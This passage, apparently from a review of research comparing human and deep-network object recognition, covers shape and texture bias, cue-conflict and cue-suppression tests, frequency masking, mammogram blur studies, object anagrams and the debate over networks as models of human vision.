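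People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise to limit further processing in the brain. They then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. The researchers didn't mention shape or texture in the instructions and told people there was no right answer. They converted the networks' 1,000 ImageNet labels to the same 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

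The score, called shape bias, is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Answers that match neither cue do not count.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ResNet-50 labeled a photograph of a cat "tabby cat" with a probability of 71 percent. When the cat's fur was replaced with elephant skin, the network's top answer was "Indian elephant", at 64 percent, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat.

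The networks had also done much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. But such pictures look unlike anything in ImageNet, which alone could explain the networks' poor performance. Geirhos and colleagues considered the cue-conflict images stronger evidence because they look more like natural photographs.

Their explanation was that a network can do well on ImageNet without using shape. A version of BagNet that uses only patches 9 pixels wide has the right label among its top five predictions for 70 percent of ImageNet photographs. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless, its shape bias rose to 81 percent.

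### The effect of training images

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) asked whether convolutional networks find shape harder to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. Some of the images were Navon figures, large letters made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned it from fewer examples, so the architecture does not prevent a network from using shape.

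Standard ImageNet training uses random crops, some of which cover as little as 8 percent of a photograph. A small crop of a cat contains fur but often no outline. When Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on central crops instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent. Changing the colors of the training images, blurring them or adding noise also raised shape bias, and the effects were cumulative. Each row of the table adds to the changes in the row above.

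| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Plus color changes, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Plus crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Plus stronger changes and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Changes to the architecture mattered less. A ResNet-50 with attention in place of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for the ordinary version. CORnet-S, designed to resemble the brain's visual system, scored 20.3 percent. A network that learned without labels, by matching differently altered copies of each photograph, reached 37.0 percent. But a network trained with labels on the same altered photographs reached 40.4 percent, so the alterations probably explain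 most of the gain.

Networks that classify images by texture still represent shape. Hermann and colleagues froze the standard networks and trained a linear classifier on a late layer's responses to the cue-conflict images. The classifier identified the shape category in 77.9 percent of the images and the texture category in 65.6 percent when it used AlexNet's last convolutional layer. With ResNet-50, it identified shape in 66.2 percent and texture in 80.9 percent. Guessing would give about 6 percent. Much of the shape information is available near the end of the network, but the final layers make little use of it.

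### Larger models and models that follow instructions

Shape bias is higher in some newer networks. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their very large transformer came closer to human shape bias than any earlier network had. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* that the only models then known to reach human levels were classifiers built from image generators.

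Gavrikov and colleagues tested vision-language models on the original cue-conflict images. When the models had to choose among the 16 categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 percent. CLIP, a network that is trained to match images with captions and is the vision encoder in many of these models, scored about 60 percent.

Because these models follow instructions, Gavrikov and colleagues could ask them directly for the shape or the texture. They also had a language model search for more effective prompts. Prompts moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49 and 72 percent, with little effect on how often it named one of the two cues. The search used the test images, so the prompts might work less well on new ones. People can also switch cues only partly. When Geirhos and colleagues had earlier asked people to ignore shape and report the texture, the participants'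 shape bias fell from 96 to about 70 percent.

These scores describe models from 2023 and early 2024. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) reused them as a comparison for networks they had trained to a nearly human shape bias. They also tested newer models on scenes whose elements form a hidden shape, such as a forest arranged like a teapot. Gemini 2.0 Flash named the shape in 21 percent of images, GPT-4o in 15 percent and Llama 4 Scout in 12 percent. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly prompted the models to find the shape, but the prompt in their methods section only asks for one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. A model that recognized the teapot could still have chosen a label for the scene.

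A high shape-bias score does not guarantee that a network can find hidden shapes. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs scores high on the cue-conflict images but found only 14 percent of the hidden shapes. It may have learned to ignore surface patterns without learning to combine distant parts of an image into a shape.

In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on seven other cue conflicts and collected ten human answers per image. None directly sets shape against texture. The closest combines the coarse detail of one photograph, its broad light and dark areas, with the fine detail of another. Another conflict prints the name of one object over a picture of a different object. For these two conflicts, the table shows the share of each observer's answers that followed the coarse detail or the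 pictured object, counting only answers that matched either cue.

| Observer | Coarse over fine detail | Object over written word |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79.5% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 44.1% | 93.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.4% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% | 88.0% |

All three models relied on coarse detail less than people did, though the measurement for people depends on how large the image appears to them. Coarse detail also differs from shape, since a sharp outline consists largely of fine detail.

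Prompts worked much better for some cues than for others. Asking Gemma-4-12B for the written word raised its share of word answers from 6.6 to 98.7 percent, while asking for the coarse picture raised its share of coarse-picture answers only from 44.1 to 56.5 percent. Several of the cues for which prompting worked poorly were hard to decode from the image information that reaches the language model, so an instruction could do little to select them.

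### Teaching people and networks two cues at once

A shape bias for familiar objects could come from a lifetime of seeing objects whose shape identifies them, or from limits on what an observer can learn. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) investigated this by teaching people and networks five categories of new objects made of colored patches. In every experiment, the overall shape predicted the category perfectly, and so did a second cue. Depending on the experiment, the second cue was the position of one colored patch, the color of one segment, the average size of the patches or the color of the whole object.

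The test images contained both cues as learned, both cues in conflict, only the shape or only the other cue. In the conflict images, an answer counted as correct if it matched the shape. The pattern of accuracy then shows which cue an observer has learned:

| Cue learned | Both cues | Conflict | Only shape | Only the other cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | High | High | High | Chance |
| The other cue | High | Low | Chance | High |
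| Both | High | Medium | High | High |

Twenty-five people took part in each of the four experiments. They relied on shape when the other cue was patch position, segment color or patch size, and got 20 to 24 percent right without it (chance was 20 percent). When the other cue was overall color, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on color. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet did better with the other cue than with shape in all four experiments.

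Malhotra and colleagues then made shape less useful by removing it from 20 percent of the training images. The network now relied almost entirely on the other cue, but people still used shape in the same three experiments. A network first trained on repainted photographs used shape more, yet it also switched to the other cue when that cue was the better predictor, even when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that late layers contain information about both cues, which would let the last layer use whichever one predicts the new labels better.

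In the segment-color and patch-position experiments, people may have relied on shape because they could not learn the other cue. When the objects had no consistent shape, other participants learned overall color almost perfectly and got 52 percent right with patch size, but stayed at chance with segment color and patch position. Telling people which cue to look for did not help. The network learned all four cues. The patch-size experiment is the clearest evidence that people preferred shape, because they ignored a cue that others could partly learn.

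### Problems with the original images

The style-transfer images have become the standard test of shape bias, but Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that this test is unreliable. One reason is that style transfer separates shape from texture according to a network's features, not human perception. A texture made of many bottles contains bottle outlines, and the Gram matrix can preserve pieces of those outlines if a feature map responds to a part such as the bottle's neck.

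Kim and colleagues looked for such leaks by comparing categories. If the cue-conflict images preserved whole shapes, networks should recognize the shapes in them well for the same categories they recognize well from silhouettes. Instead, networks' accuracy on the shapes was mainly related to their accuracy on line drawings, not silhouettes. Their accuracy on the textures was also related to how well they recognized pure shapes, which should not happen if the textures contain no shape.

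Style transfer also gives no control over how strong each cue is. In one image, elephant skin almost completely hides the shape of a keyboard. To measure how recognizable the cues are, Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the original images. Another 66 people named the cues in a new set, which shows one cue at a time. Fleiss' κ measures agreement among many people, corrected for chance.

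| Images | Cue | People's accuracy | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shape | 78% | 0.73 |
| Original | Texture | 42% | 0.29 |
| New | Shape | 99% | 0.98 |
| New | Texture | 87% | 0.80 |

This imbalance affects how to interpret the human score. Suppose an observer recognizes the shape in 78 percent of the original images and the texture in 42 percent, independently of each other, and picks one at random after recognizing both. The observer then reports the shape for 0.78 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.78 × 0.42 = 0.616 of the images and the texture for 0.42 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.78 × 0.42 = 0.256. The shape bias is 0.616 / (0.616 + 0.256), or 71 percent, although the observer has no preference. People's 96 percent is well above that. But when people were told to report texture, they scored 70 percent, which may be due as much to the difficulty of recognizing the textures as to any difficulty in ignoring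 shape.

Another problem is that the score is a ratio, so a network that gives 8 percent shape answers and 2 percent texture answers has the same shape bias as one that gives 80 and 20 percent. The results of Hermann and colleagues include an example. A ResNet-50 trained to detect how far a photograph had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3 percent, compared with 21.9 percent for one trained with labels. It gave only slightly more shape answers (14.2 percent against 13.5), and its score was higher mostly because it gave fewer texture answers (29.8 percent against 48.2).

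Kim and colleagues also object to counting only the test's own categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, and rabbits are not in the test, its answer is counted as "cat". With all 1,000 labels available, convolutional networks on average named the shape in 4 percent of the original images and the texture in 21 percent, which corresponds to a shape bias of 16 percent. With restricted labels, they named the shape in 20 percent and the texture in 30 percent, a shape bias of 40 percent. Restricting the labels therefore distorts the score by raising the measured shape bias, so it can't explain why these networks looked biased toward texture.

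### A test with one cue per image

Kim and colleagues made new images for a test called REFINED-BIAS. They chose ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberries. For the shape images, they blurred the inside of each object and drew its remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, they cut patches from inside each object, away from its edges, and shuffled them.

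The score uses the network's ranking of all its labels. If $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for image $i$, the network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of $1/r_i$ over the $N$ images that show it:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 on three images would give a mean reciprocal rank of (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of texture and shape sensitivity. For a standard ResNet-50 it was 0.49, which is almost balanced, compared with 0.77 on the original images.

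The two tests also gave different results for training methods. On the original images, adversarial training raised shape preference more than methods designed to promote the use of shape. Adversarial training had no significant effect on the new images, but the shape-promoting methods raised shape preference. A high shape bias on the original images would therefore be weak evidence that the adversarially trained network at the top of the 2025 ClickMe comparison uses human-like cues.

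The original images had produced contradictory results on whether shape bias goes with accuracy. Among ResNet-50s with different training, more accurate networks relied more on texture, but among different architectures with the same training, they relied more on shape. Hermann and colleagues had found the same contradiction. In REFINED-BIAS, a stronger shape preference went with higher accuracy in both comparisons. The more accurate ResNet-50s were also more sensitive to both shape and texture, which a ratio alone cannot show.

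However, REFINED-BIAS compares how well a network recognizes an hourglass from its contours with how well it recognizes a strawberry from its surface, without putting the two in conflict. A network could do both equally well and still answer "strawberry" whenever an hourglass has a strawberry's surface. The measured balance between shape and texture also depends on which categories the researchers choose. When Kim and colleagues used less distinctive categories, the four kinds of training expected to promote reliance on shape no longer had significant effects, but adversarial training had a significant effect.

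### What survives of the texture bias

Later studies replicated the original result with the original kind of image. Hermann and colleagues measured nearly the same shape bias for ResNet-50 as Geirhos and colleagues had, and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) and *The Shape of Events* (2026) again found that networks with standard training mostly followed texture when the cues conflicted. Networks also differed from people on REFINED-BIAS, where convolutional networks recognized 46 percent of shapes and 63 percent of textures on average, while people recognized shapes better than textures. The networks had to choose among 1,000 labels and people among far fewer, so the only valid comparison is which cue each recognized better. The networks' average also includes BagNets, which cannot see a whole outline, so it may exaggerate the difference for ordinary networks.

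Deep networks do not in general recognize objects by texture. Their shape bias changes with cropping, training data and prompts, and most of the vision-language models answer by shape more often than by texture. Many newer networks also represent shape independently of texture. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal responses of recent transformers to separate objects from their backgrounds. For most of the transformers, the classifiers still worked after the researchers replaced the textures at random.

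A texture answer also does not show that a network relies on texture. A network could call the elephant-skinned cat an elephant and still recognize an ordinary cat whose fur is blurred. *The Shape of Events* therefore describes its scores as a preference, not as reliance. Other tests avoid conflicting cues. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppress one cue at a time in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, and the Configural Shape Score in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) measures sensitivity to how an object's parts are arranged.

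## Removing or rearranging one cue at a time

To find out which cues an observer relies on, researchers can weaken one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measure how far accuracy falls. If an observer's accuracy is $A_{\text{orig}}$ on the original photographs and $A_{\text{sup}}$ on the altered ones, then

$$\text{retained accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{sup}}}{A_{\text{orig}}}$$

Repeating this for several cues shows how much accuracy drops for each one. Researchers can compare the pattern of drops between people and networks even if the two started with different accuracy.

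An observer can prefer a cue in a conflict without relying on it. Suppose a network adds up points of evidence and chooses the category with the most points, as long as that category has at least 3. Fur or skin is worth 5 points and an outline is worth 4. The network calls every image of a cat with elephant skin an elephant, so its shape bias is zero. But smoothing away the fur in an ordinary cat image still leaves the outline's 4 points, which are enough for "cat", so the network retains 100 percent of its accuracy without texture.

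This network would also recognize the cat from its fur alone, so it retains 100 percent without shape too. As with Network B, whose occlusion map was blank, a small loss shows only that an observer can do without a cue, and the observer may still use that cue when it is present. A large loss can also mislead, because altering a picture may confuse an observer in ways unrelated to the missing cue.

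### Weakening shape, texture and color

Burgert and colleagues took this approach in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* because they had several objections to the cue-conflict experiment. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture received more evidence for the texture than for the shape. People also answered by clicking silhouette-like icons of the objects, which may have nudged them toward shape when they were unsure.

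*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* provides evidence for the first objection. Doshi and colleagues removed the texture from the background and left it on the object. Shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks, about as much as it does with training on repainted photographs. The networks never saw the icons, so the icons could have affected only the human scores.

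For their own experiment, Burgert and colleagues used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways. Cutting a photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts the overall outline, or global shape. Using a 6-by-6 grid also disrupts local shape, the shape of parts such as a dog's muzzle. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges weakens texture, and converting the photograph to grayscale removes color.

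Twenty people saw each photograph once, in one randomly chosen version, for 200 milliseconds. After a noise pattern, they picked a category from an alphabetical grid of names or clicked "not clear". The table shows the share of original accuracy that people and three of the networks retained.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
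| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, older training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so training must explain the difference between them. The newer one trained for 600 passes through ImageNet instead of 100, on more heavily altered images. CLIP, which learned from images and captions, came closest to people overall. But newer training did not help every architecture. MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, retained only 22 percent of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted.

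Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias toward texture. But by their own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52 percent of the texture intact, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18 percent of the shape. The older ResNet-50 might have lost much more accuracy if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape.

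Comparing observers on the same altered images avoids this problem. When texture was suppressed, the older ResNet-50 lost 20 percent of its accuracy and people lost 2 percent. The network was therefore less robust than people to the loss of texture, even though disrupting local shape cues reduced its accuracy more than suppressing texture did.

Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, the researchers drew the edges of an 8-by-8 shuffle onto unshuffled photographs. The older ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the lines alone and 0.07 with shuffled pieces. The newer one scored 0.55 and 0.34, so the lines alone could account for most of its loss. The lines also interrupt some of the object's contours, so not all of this effect is an artifact. People did not take this control test, so it is unclear how much the new edges contributed to their losses.

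The scoring rule also affected the networks' results. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When Burgert and colleagues instead took the most probable category as the network's answer, ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network, rose from 65 to 75 percent with local shape disrupted, almost the same as people. The older ResNet-50 rose only from 28 to 36 percent, so its difference from people does not depend on this rule.

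The experiment has other limits. The researchers chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence, so harder photographs might give a different profile. Some newer networks had also trained on images with erased or pasted patches, which may have prepared them for shuffled pieces.

The cues a network relies on also depend on its training images. The researchers trained ResNet-50s from scratch on medical and aerial images. Most of the medical networks lost much of their accuracy without color, while the aerial ones depended more on texture than networks for ordinary photographs did. Fields and residential areas often differ more in surface pattern than in outline, so relying on texture can be sensible.

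### Noise at different levels of detail

The smoothing filter removes some fine detail along with texture. Researchers can study detail more precisely in terms of spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across an image. Higher frequencies carry finer detail. An octave is a doubling of frequency.

*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) used critical band masking, which covers a frequency band with noise instead of removing it. Fletcher first developed the method for hearing. The researchers converted ImageNet photographs to grayscale, reduced their contrast and added noise at one of four strengths in one of seven octave-wide bands. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the photographs into 16 categories.

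For each band, the researchers estimated how much noise brought an observer's accuracy down to 50 percent. If a little noise is enough, the band is important to that observer. They then fitted a bell curve to the sensitivities across bands. If the curve has standard deviation $\sigma$, measured in octaves, its width at half its height is

$$\text{bandwidth} = 2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$$

The human bandwidth was one octave, similar to earlier measurements for letters and striped patterns. The networks' bandwidths ranged from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to 6.0 for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. Noise too coarse or too fine to affect people therefore disrupted the networks. Networks with narrower bandwidths tended to have a higher shape bias, and bandwidth alone explained 29 percent of the variance in shape bias.

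Whether adversarial training makes a network more human-like depends on the measure. More adversarial training widened the bandwidth, making it less human-like, but an adversarially trained network best matched people's marks in the 2025 ClickMe comparison.

Part of the difference in bandwidth could come from a general sensitivity to noise. The sensitivity scale runs from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means that even the strongest noise leaves accuracy above 50 percent, and each step up means that half as much noise is enough to bring accuracy down to 50 percent. In this invented example, both observers are most sensitive to noise in the same band, but the second tolerates only a quarter as much noise as the first in every band.

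| Observer | Sensitivity from the coarsest to the finest band | Width at half height |
|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive to noise | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 2 octaves |
| More sensitive to noise | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 | 4 octaves |

The first observer's sensitivity also varies among the bands with a score of 0, but the noise in the experiment is too weak to reveal it. The second observer therefore appears to use a range of frequencies twice as wide, although the two differ only in how much noise they tolerate. In the real data, the adversarially trained networks with wider bandwidths were also more sensitive to noise at their peak, as this effect would produce. Testing people with stronger noise would show how much of the gap remains.

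Subramanian and colleagues note that covering a frequency band with noise and removing it give different results in people, so the one-octave bandwidth describes which noise interferes with recognition and may not include every frequency that people can use.

### Blurred mammograms

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, blurred mammograms to remove fine detail. Ten radiologists judged whether each breast in 720 exams contained a malignant lesion. Each radiologist read every exam only once, at one of nine blur levels (including no blur), so that nobody could remember a sharper version. Five trained copies of each of two network designs judged all the exams at every level.

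Because each radiologist saw only one version of an exam, the researchers used a statistical model to separate the effect of blur from the difficulty of the case and the habits of the reader. The probability that reader $r$ calls breast $n$ malignant at blur level $s$ is

$$p = \text{logistic}\big(b_g + \mu_n + \gamma_{s,g} + \nu_{r,g}\big)$$

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability. For lesions of type $g$, $b_g$ is the general tendency to answer "malignant", $\mu_n$ adjusts for the particular breast and $\nu_{r,g}$ for the reader. The term of interest is $\gamma_{s,g}$, the effect of the blur.

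The results differed by type of lesion. Blurring microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium, made both radiologists and networks less confident and less accurate. This is weak evidence about whether they use the same cues, because the blur erases the specks themselves and would harm any competent observer. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blur had almost no effect on radiologists but made the networks worse. When Makino and colleagues pooled the two types of lesion, the networks seemed about as robust as the radiologists.

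The researchers also trained networks on blurred mammograms. These networks distinguished malignant soft tissue lesions from other cases about as well as the original networks did on sharp images. Coarse detail is therefore enough to identify these lesions, and the original networks did worse on blurred images mainly because they had been trained only on sharp ones. They may have relied on fine detail they did not need, or the blur may have disrupted how they processed coarse detail.

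Seven radiologists marked up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 exams to help locate the fine detail the networks were using. For soft tissue lesions, blurring only the area outside these regions harmed the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. This is stronger evidence than overlap between an importance map and an annotation, because it shows that changes outside the marked regions affected the networks' predictions. There were only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, though both network designs gave similar results.

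Radiologists who can do without fine detail may still use it when it is available. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, removing only the coarsest detail did not harm radiologists' performance on visible cancers, and it helped them recognize abnormal mammograms taken years before a lesion became visible.

### Bodies and backgrounds

Researchers can also remove whole parts of a scene. *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks* (Aglinskas and Anzellotti, 2025) examines whether people and networks recognize an action from the body or from its surroundings. The researchers made two versions of each video, one with the body on a black background and one with the body erased and the gap filled in. The filled area had the same shape in every frame so that its outline would not reveal the pose.

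The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on original frames from 121 actions, then selected the 50 actions it recognized best so that its failures would not simply reflect difficult categories. Twenty-eight people watched videos of these 50 actions and picked from five answers for each. They saw the background-only videos first and the originals last. The researchers gave the network the same choices.

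With five choices, guessing gives 20 percent, so the simple ratio would credit an observer with some retained accuracy even if it had lost all ability to recognize the action. Burgert and colleagues use a correction for other experiments in their paper that also works here:

$$\frac{A_{\text{sup}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{orig}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

The last two columns of the table apply this correction to the results of Aglinskas and Anzellotti.

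| Observer | Original videos | Body only | Background only | Retained with body only | Retained with background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 93.9% | 76.3% | 94% | 72% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 52.5% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 0% | 62% |
| Two-stream network | 66.3% | 62.5% | 42.5% | 92% | 49% |

People did better when shown only the body than when shown only the background, while the ordinary network performed at chance when shown only the body. Basketball is usually played on a basketball court, so a network can learn to recognize the court without learning to recognize what the player is doing.

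The two-stream network has one ResNet-50 for the body and another for the background, and adds their outputs. Aglinskas and Anzellotti trained it to minimize the sum of three errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{body}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{background}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{combined}}$$

The first term still penalizes the body stream for its own mistakes, even if the background is enough to get the combined answer right. This network had a more human-like profile and was more accurate on the original videos.

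However, the two-stream network had trained on images of bodies against black backgrounds, while the ordinary network had never seen such images. The ordinary network's 20 percent score on them may therefore partly reflect the unfamiliar format. Its 40 percent score on backgrounds alone is more informative, because it shows that the network could recognize many actions without seeing a person.

### Rearranging the same 16 pieces

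People retained 97 percent of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled nine pieces of a photograph, so they can often recognize objects without the overall arrangement. But this does not show how well people or networks can use the arrangement. Doshi and colleagues therefore made pairs of images in which only the arrangement distinguishes two objects. For example, the same 16 square pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

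The researchers created these "object anagrams" with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text description. At every step, the model estimated the noise for a picture of a wolf. The researchers then rearranged the picture's squares, and the model estimated the noise again, this time for an elephant. They returned the squares of the elephant estimate to their original places, combined the two estimates and used the result to update the picture. After many steps, the same squares formed a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

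The dataset has 72 pairs from nine animal categories. The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which an observer recognizes both images:

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{\text{pairs with both images right}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

An observer that registers which pieces are present but not where they are must give the same answer to both images. It could get half the images right by always recognizing one of the two animals, but its Configural Shape Score would be zero. Guessing independently among nine categories gives a score of 1/81, or about 1.2 percent.

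Doshi and colleagues compared two vision transformers of the same size. One, trained on labeled photographs, had an ImageNet accuracy of 76 percent but a Configural Shape Score of only 24 percent, meaning that it recognized both images in 24 percent of the pairs. The other, SigLIP, which had learned to match images with text, had an ImageNet accuracy of 75 percent and a Configural Shape Score of 78 percent.

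Some of this gap could have other causes. The anagrams look like paintings, and SigLIP's training images from the web probably included more paintings than ImageNet does. SigLIP also matched each image with descriptions of the nine animals, while the researchers converted the other network's 1,000 ImageNet labels into the nine categories. Testing both networks on ordinary paintings of the same animals would show how much of the gap comes from arrangement.

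A network might also recognize the animals from small details where neighboring pieces meet, since these details change with the arrangement. BagNets can detect such details but cannot relate distant parts of an image. They recognized both images in only 1 to 6 percent of the pairs, so these details alone are not enough.

To find out how a network uses the arrangement, Doshi and colleagues altered the attention layers of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned without labels and scored 61 percent. DINOv2 divides an image into 256 patches, much smaller than the 16 puzzle pieces. In one condition, each patch could exchange information only with patches up to one or two steps away, and in the other, only with patches farther away. They changed a limited part of the network at a time and let the token that collects information for the final answer attend to every patch.

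Restricting patches to their neighbors greatly reduced the score, especially in the middle layers, while blocking the neighbors had little effect. The transformer that scored 24 percent depended less on distant patches. These results support the idea that DINOv2 recognizes anagrams by relating distant parts of the image. But the neighbors-only condition also removes far more information. At most 13 patches lie within two steps, counting the patch itself, so this condition blocks at least 243 of the 256 patches, while the distant-only condition blocks no more than 13. A fairer test would compare letting each patch attend to its 13 nearest patches with letting it attend to 13 distant ones.

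The networks' internal responses show the same pattern. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another network with a score of 78 percent, two images made of the same pieces produced similar responses even if they showed different animals. In the late layers, two different wolves produced more similar responses than a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces. In a ResNet-50 with a score of 17 percent, sharing pieces affected similarity more than showing the same animal did, even in the last layer.

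Adversarial training and training on repainted photographs both raise shape bias, but they had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score. Across the 86 networks, reliance on the object instead of its background correlated more strongly with this score (0.76) than with shape bias (0.32).

### Can good predictions show a shared mechanism?

Many researchers compare networks with people or monkeys by showing both a varied set of images and measuring how well the network predicts behavior or brain activity. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that such predictions cannot establish that a network works like human vision. They borrow Guest and Martin's example of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but has a different mechanism. They argue that researchers should instead run controlled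 experiments that change one property of the images to test a hypothesis.

Bowers and colleagues describe simulations by Dujmović and colleagues that demonstrate the problem. The simulations used representational similarity analysis, a common way to compare a network with a brain. This method measures how differently a system responds to the two images in every pair, then correlates these differences between the two systems. Dujmović and colleagues added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, in a position that revealed the category, and networks learned to use the patch.

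The researchers could also choose the patch positions to imitate the monkeys' brain responses. For instance, if neurons respond similarly to two categories, the patches for those categories can be close together. With these positions, a network that relied on the patches matched recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex about as well as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the same photographs without patches. A network could therefore get a high similarity score while ignoring the objects.

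Averaging can hide differences that a controlled experiment would reveal. Brain-Score is a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behavior. It includes data from an experiment that compared photographs with line drawings, but its overall score averages across these conditions, so it does not show whether a network has the same difficulties with drawings as people do. Bowers and colleagues also report that one network scored 0.783 on one of the benchmark's two datasets for the primary visual cortex and 0.245 on the other, which makes their average hard to interpret.

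Several researchers published replies. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) object that Bowers and colleagues offer no alternative model and would split the field into separate explanations for separate phenomena. They want models that can process any image, a common system for evaluating them, and more human comparisons in Brain-Score. These changes would make it harder for a model to succeed by explaining only a few experiments. But adding a controlled experiment to Brain-Score would help only if the score preserved the differences between the experiment's conditions.

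Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, argue that the failure of one network does not count against networks in general, because researchers can use them to express many hypotheses about vision. They want models to explain both natural images and designed experiments. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) likewise see networks as a framework that can cover many psychological phenomena at once. In the two ResNet-50s that Burgert and colleagues tested, changing the training more than doubled the accuracy retained when local shape was disrupted, so one network's failure should not rule out its architecture.

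Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, also expect many of today's limitations to disappear, and think a model should both explain and predict. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) also reports that networks often use different strategies from people, and that the problem is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate. It proposes better training to fix this.

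In their response to commentators, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) accept that networks will have an important role in modeling human vision, but disagree with some commentators about what models are for and how to compare them with people. The debate continued in Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), which emphasizes that a result supports a claim only if the test could have shown the claim to be false.

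By that standard, CLIP's results in the experiment by Burgert and colleagues are better evidence of similarity to people than a high average score would be. CLIP's retained accuracy was within about 3 percentage points of people's for all four changes, while most of the other networks differed by more than that on at least one. But as with shared errors, people and CLIP could still have used different details of the shuffled photographs.

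## Images and sounds generated from a network's own representation

Researchers who blur a photograph or shuffle its pieces have already decided which cues to test, but a network may also depend on a cue nobody thought of. To find such cues, researchers can choose a response inside the network, search for an image or sound that produces it, and ask people what they see or hear.

This design can also reveal invariances, the changes to an input that make no difference to an observer. A person recognizes a dog whether it faces left or right, and a word whether a man or a woman says it. An importance map scores the places in one image, so it cannot show what other content in those places would produce the same response from the network.

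### How to make a model metamer

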